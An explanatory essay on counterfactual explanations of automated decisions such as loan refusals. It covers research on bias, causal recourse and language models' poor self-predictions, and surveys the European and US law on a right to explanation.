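Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted the first-year grades of American law students from their earlier grades, their entrance exam score and their race. Models trained on these data are known to be biased against black students. A predicted score of 0 meant an average grade, and the researchers asked what would have given each of five students a score of 0:

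| Predicted score | Exam score | Race in the data | What would have given a score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 39.0 | White | An exam score of 34.0 |
| 0.54 | 48.0 | White | An exam score of 32.4 |
| −0.77 | 28.0 | Black | An exam score of 33.5, and being white |
| −0.83 | 28.5 | Black | An exam score of 35.8, and being white |
| −0.57 | 18.3 | White | An exam score of 34.9 |

The third and fourth students would have learned that the network treated them differently because of their race, which neither could have learned from a high overall accuracy. The other three would have learned nothing about race, although the same network judged them. Wachter and colleagues warn that if a counterfactual changes someone's race, the decision depended on race, but if it leaves race unchanged, that is no evidence that race was irrelevant. They think large statistical studies are probably better than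 explanations of single decisions for finding systematic bias.

Their first attempts on these data had two problems. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4, so the researchers had to restrict it to those two values. They had also begun with a distance that ignored how much each feature varies. Because grades cover a much smaller range than exam scores, this distance counted even large changes in grades as small. The search returned a counterfactual in which one student's earlier grade average was 8.4, although the highest average among the five students was 3.7.

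"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" describes a second experiment, using a network trained to predict the risk of diabetes from eight facts about a patient. One patient would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a test had been 154.3. This explanation is short and true of the network, but it doesn't tell her how to change her insulin level or whether doing so would make her healthier.

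### Six answers, and who chooses between them

Box A would approve 8,281 combinations of income and debt, so there are 8,281 true statements about what would have got our applicant her loan. Most involve more change than necessary. If we leave those out, six remain:

| Income | Debt | Cost if the MAD for debt is 4 | Cost if the MAD for debt is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 58 | 19 | 1.05 | 0.9 |
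| 56 | 18 | 1.10 | 0.8 |
| 54 | 17 | 1.15 | 0.7 |
| 52 | 16 | 1.20 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 15 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

A loan officer who could give only one answer would tell the applicant to earn more if the MAD for debt is 4, and to owe less if it is 10. The applicant and the program are the same in both columns, and only the variation in other customers' debts differs. If the bank took over a rival whose customers had a wider range of debts, its explanation of the same refusal could switch from her income to her debt.

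Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan made this one of their objections in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). They argue that the distribution of the training data cannot show how changes in different features compare in difficulty for a particular person. Paying off the same debt may be easy for someone with savings and impossible for someone without. They add that choosing among explanations gives lenders considerable power over the people who receive them. For example, a bank that sells debt-consolidation loans might prefer explanations that mention debt.

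Wachter and colleagues anticipated some of this. They call their distance measure a sensible first choice that people should refine for each task, and they suggest giving several different counterfactuals instead of one. Giving several works well for Box A, since the bank could show the applicant all six rows and let her choose. With 50 features, the list would be far too long, and somebody would again have to decide what to leave out.

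The arbitrary choice of distance affects which statement the bank picks, but not whether that statement is true. The program would have approved her with an income of 60, and also with a debt of 15, whatever the MADs are. As with Caesar's catapults, two people can give different answers without either being wrong. The first row therefore doesn't show that income was the only reason for the refusal.

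Looking for the closest altered input works less well with photographs. Researchers already had methods for finding the smallest change to an image that makes a network classify it differently, and Wachter and colleagues observe that these methods produce counterfactuals. The change is often a pattern too faint to see. It reveals a weakness in the network but doesn't help a doctor who wants to know what would have made a mole look harmless. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the altered input must be close to the original and also something that could really occur, and that researchers need a better way to describe realistic images before counterfactuals can reliably explain decisions about them.

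### Changing the form and changing one's life

Suppose the applicant takes the bank's advice and finds a job that pays 10 more, but it is in another town, so she borrows 3 to buy a car. Her income is now 60 and her debt 23, so her score is 60 − 46 = 14, and Box A declines her again. If every further 10 of income brought another 3 of debt, a total rise of 20 would give her 70 − 52 = 18, still too low, and a rise of 30 would give her 80 − 58 = 22, which is enough. She would need a rise about two and a half times as large as the one the bank mentioned.

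Barocas and colleagues object that a feature in a model often doesn't correspond to an action a person can take. An applicant who needs an income of 60 has to ask for a rise, work longer hours or change jobs, and each of these may affect other features, as well as parts of her life that the bank knows nothing about. The advice also assumes the program will stay the same. If the bank raises its pass mark to 25 while she is looking for work, an income of 60 won't be enough even if her debt hasn't changed.

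Researchers use the word recourse for a person's ability to get a different decision by changing things within her control. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera argued in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) that advice about recourse has to take account of causes. They imagined a lender who approves a loan if an applicant's salary plus five times her bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank reaches only $200,000. If she changed one number and the other stayed the same, she would need a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30 per cent of what they earn, raising her salary to $85,000 also raises her balance to $28,000, and she qualifies because 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. Ignoring causes made her task look harder than it was, whereas it made the task look easier for the applicant in our own example.

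Karimi and colleagues propose searching for the easiest set of actions instead of the nearest altered application, and using a causal model to work out the effects of each action. In related work with Julius von Kügelgen, they showed that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations that connect the features. Such a model is hard to get because a bank rarely knows, for example, how a customer's debt will respond to a new job.

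Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats features as independent. They defend this partly by arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and explain, and that counterfactuals can help people check their records for mistakes. If a clerk typed someone's income as 50 when it was 60, correcting the error changes nothing else in the record, so a counterfactual that changes only income is exactly right.

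The objection and the reply are about different claims. "If the form had said 60 and 20, the program would have approved it" is only about the program, so it is true whatever would have happened to her debt. "If she had earned 10 more, the program would have approved her" also depends on what else in her life would have changed, so it may be false. The causal objection is decisive against a bank that presents the first claim as if it were the second. It doesn't undermine the first claim as an explanation of the program, so it leaves open whether people can understand a model this way.

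It also shows that the three aims can conflict. The two black law students could not change their race, so a method limited to things they could change would have hidden the fact that gave them grounds to complain. If the bank limited the search to changes in income and debt, sensibly assuming that few people will move house to get a loan, it would find no change that would get a loan for an applicant from Box B's excluded postcode. A bank that took this empty result seriously would look for the reason, but a bank that reported only successful searches might never notice it.

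### Asking a language model what would change its answer

A user can ask a language model what would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether models answer this question correctly. They gave seven models short descriptions and asked for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million, given its area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. They then asked each model to change the description so that its prediction would be the opposite.

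The researchers could check the answers because they had kept the problems small. Each task had two to four features and fewer than 2,000 possible descriptions, so they ran every description through the model and recorded every prediction. This gave them a complete table, like Box C's, from which they could find the smallest change that altered the prediction. They tested each proposed change in a new conversation so that the earlier answer would not influence the model.

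When asked for a counterfactual without further conditions, the models nearly always gave changes that worked but were much too large. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but on house prices its changes overshot the smallest one that would have worked by an average of 42 per cent of the distance across the whole dataset. When it had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it chose the largest and best-equipped house available in 46 per cent of cases. The equivalent explanation for our loan applicant would be that she would have been approved with an income of 200 and no debt.

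When asked for the smallest change that would alter their output, the models usually changed too little. On a task about people's incomes, the average success rate fell from 97 per cent to 36 per cent. In the loan example, the program would now wrongly tell the applicant that an income of 53 would have been enough. Across all models and tasks, the exact smallest change was found 2.9 per cent of the time in the first setting and 14.9 per cent in the second. Models that did extra reasoning before answering did no better.

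Mayne and colleagues considered whether the models' predictions might be too erratic to forecast. They reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3, and its predictions stayed the same except for descriptions close to the borderline. Of the changes that had originally failed, 91 per cent failed under all 50 wordings. The models could also calculate the distance measure reliably. The most likely remaining explanation is that the models were bad at predicting their own behaviour.

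Newer models have replaced all seven, so the exact figures may be out of date. The tasks were also artificial, and a model might describe its own judgments more accurately on subjects that people often discuss. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines what makes such explanations reliable. It measures whether a change reverses the prediction, how small the change is, and how much it overlaps with the evidence that human readers marked as important. The overlap needs careful interpretation, because a model could choose the same words as a person while relying on something else.

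Anyone who can use a language model can test the counterfactuals it writes by making the change and asking again, which gives them a clear advantage over the other reasons it writes. A bank that wants to give customers accurate counterfactuals can search for changes that work by running the model many times, as it would with any other program, so it doesn't need to ask the model for them.

### Changing the inside instead of the input

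An experiment that replaces a model's internal activations is also a counterfactual test. When the engineer changed Box A's stored 40 to 20 and the program approved the loan, she learned what would have happened if that number had been different. Changing the stored number fits Woodward's definition of an intervention as well as changing the applicant's debt does. Wachter and colleagues compare their own changes to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "mini-surgeries", which set one variable by hand and leave the rest of the system alone. Pearl's method doesn't require that variable to be an input.

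The case for opening models and the case for counterfactual explanations therefore differ in where people make the change. Here is what happens to the refused application, with an income of 50 and a debt of 20, when an engineer changes one thing in Box A or Box C:

| What she changes | Box A | Box C |
|---|---|---|
| Debt on the form, from 20 to 15 | Approves | Approves |
| Stored double of the debt, from 40 to 20 | Approves | Has no such number |
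| Pass mark, from 20 to 10 | Approves | Has no pass mark |
| The row for this application, from "decline" to "approve" | Has no such row | Approves |

The two programs compute the same function, so every counterfactual about the inputs has the same answer for both. Their answers differ in the other three rows. If explaining means answering what-if questions, someone who can answer them about a program's inside as well as its inputs has explained more. A supporter of Woodward's view has no principled reason to stop at the inputs, although she may have a practical one, since the applicant can change her debt but only the bank can change the pass mark.

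Claims about mechanisms also rest on counterfactuals, so the two methods share some problems. When Box B first refused the applicant, she had a low score and lived in the excluded postcode. Changing only her score or only her postcode would not have helped, so testing one change at a time would suggest that neither mattered. Likewise, if a network has two routes to the same answer, blocking only one would suggest that it didn't matter.

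Unrealistic changes are a problem both in a model's input, as when someone adds an invisible pattern to a photograph, and inside the model, as when someone replaces an activation. Researchers who look inside a model still have to decide which changes are worth making.

### What the law requires

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant to the specific principal reasons, such as insufficient income. The lender doesn't have to say how much more income the applicant needed, so a lawful notice can contain less information than a counterfactual.

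In Europe, lawyers argued for several years about whether people had a right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. It mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in a recital, an introductory passage that guides the interpretation of an EU law but is not binding. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore gave people no binding right to such an explanation, only to a general overview of how a company's system worked. Selbst and Julia Powles replied that year that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, and that the entitlement to it therefore amounts to a right to explanation.

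Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals partly to get around the dispute. Companies could provide them voluntarily, for both favorable and unfavorable decisions, without revealing trade secrets or trying to describe a network with millions of parameters.

The EU's highest court settled much of the argument in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too poor. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved, and the court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the EU court what the company had to provide. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on case C-203/22, the company must describe "the procedure and principles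 actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how.

The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed, but the Court did not require it. It also held that handing over an algorithm alone is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. A bank therefore could not satisfy the law by sending a customer its network's weights or the 4,040,100 rows of Box C.

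If a company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests on each side. National law cannot automatically exclude the customer's right to an explanation whenever a trade secret is involved.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the main European federation of consumer groups, reads the judgment as recognising a "genuine right to explanation". If that is correct, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi lost the argument about whether the right exists. The Court did accept counterfactuals as one way to meet it, but a counterfactual alone may not be enough. If Box B refuses an applicant from another postcode, and the bank tells her only that an income of 60 would have secured approval, she will not learn that the program also checked where she lives.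 The Court requires the firm to make clear which data it used, so the bank should presumably tell her about the postcode as well.

It is less clear what a bank should do if its own engineers can't describe the principles that a trained network applied. The Court did not say that anyone must reverse-engineer the network. The bank could probably describe how the result varies with each fact about the customer, which it can do without opening the network, but a later court might ask whether that describes the procedure "actually applied".

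Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers decisions based on output from certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on a person who believes that they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making and the main elements of the decision. The leasing-industry federation Leaseurope notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the article could apply to a loan refusal.

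The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. An article published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on automated decisions, suggests that the GDPR may therefore limit Article 86's practical effect. Article 86 could still matter when a loan officer makes the final decision with a program's help, since the GDPR's rules on automated decisions mainly cover those made without meaningful human involvement.

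The effective date of Article 86 is unclear. Before the EU amended the AI Act, Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave it as 2 August 2026. The amendments, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the rules that classify systems like credit scorers as high-risk, and the duties that go with them, to 2 December 2027, but did not mention Article 86. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the rest of the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Read literally, Article 86 has applied since that date, but it depends on a category whose rules do not apply until December 2027.

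Another amended provision may further delay the rights under Article 86 for many people. If a high-risk system was already in use before the postponed rules apply, the AI Act will cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards, with separate arrangements for public authorities. A bank that keeps its current program unchanged could therefore argue that its customers have no rights under Article 86 even in 2028. They would still have their rights under the GDPR, although the European Commission has proposed amending that law too. Those proposals were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

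BEUC wants official guidelines to require explanations that help people recognise when somebody has broken the law, for example by using biased data or failing to supervise a system properly. A counterfactual about an applicant's own income or debt would reveal neither. She could learn from it that 10 more in income would have been enough, without learning that nobody at the bank had ever checked the program's decisions.
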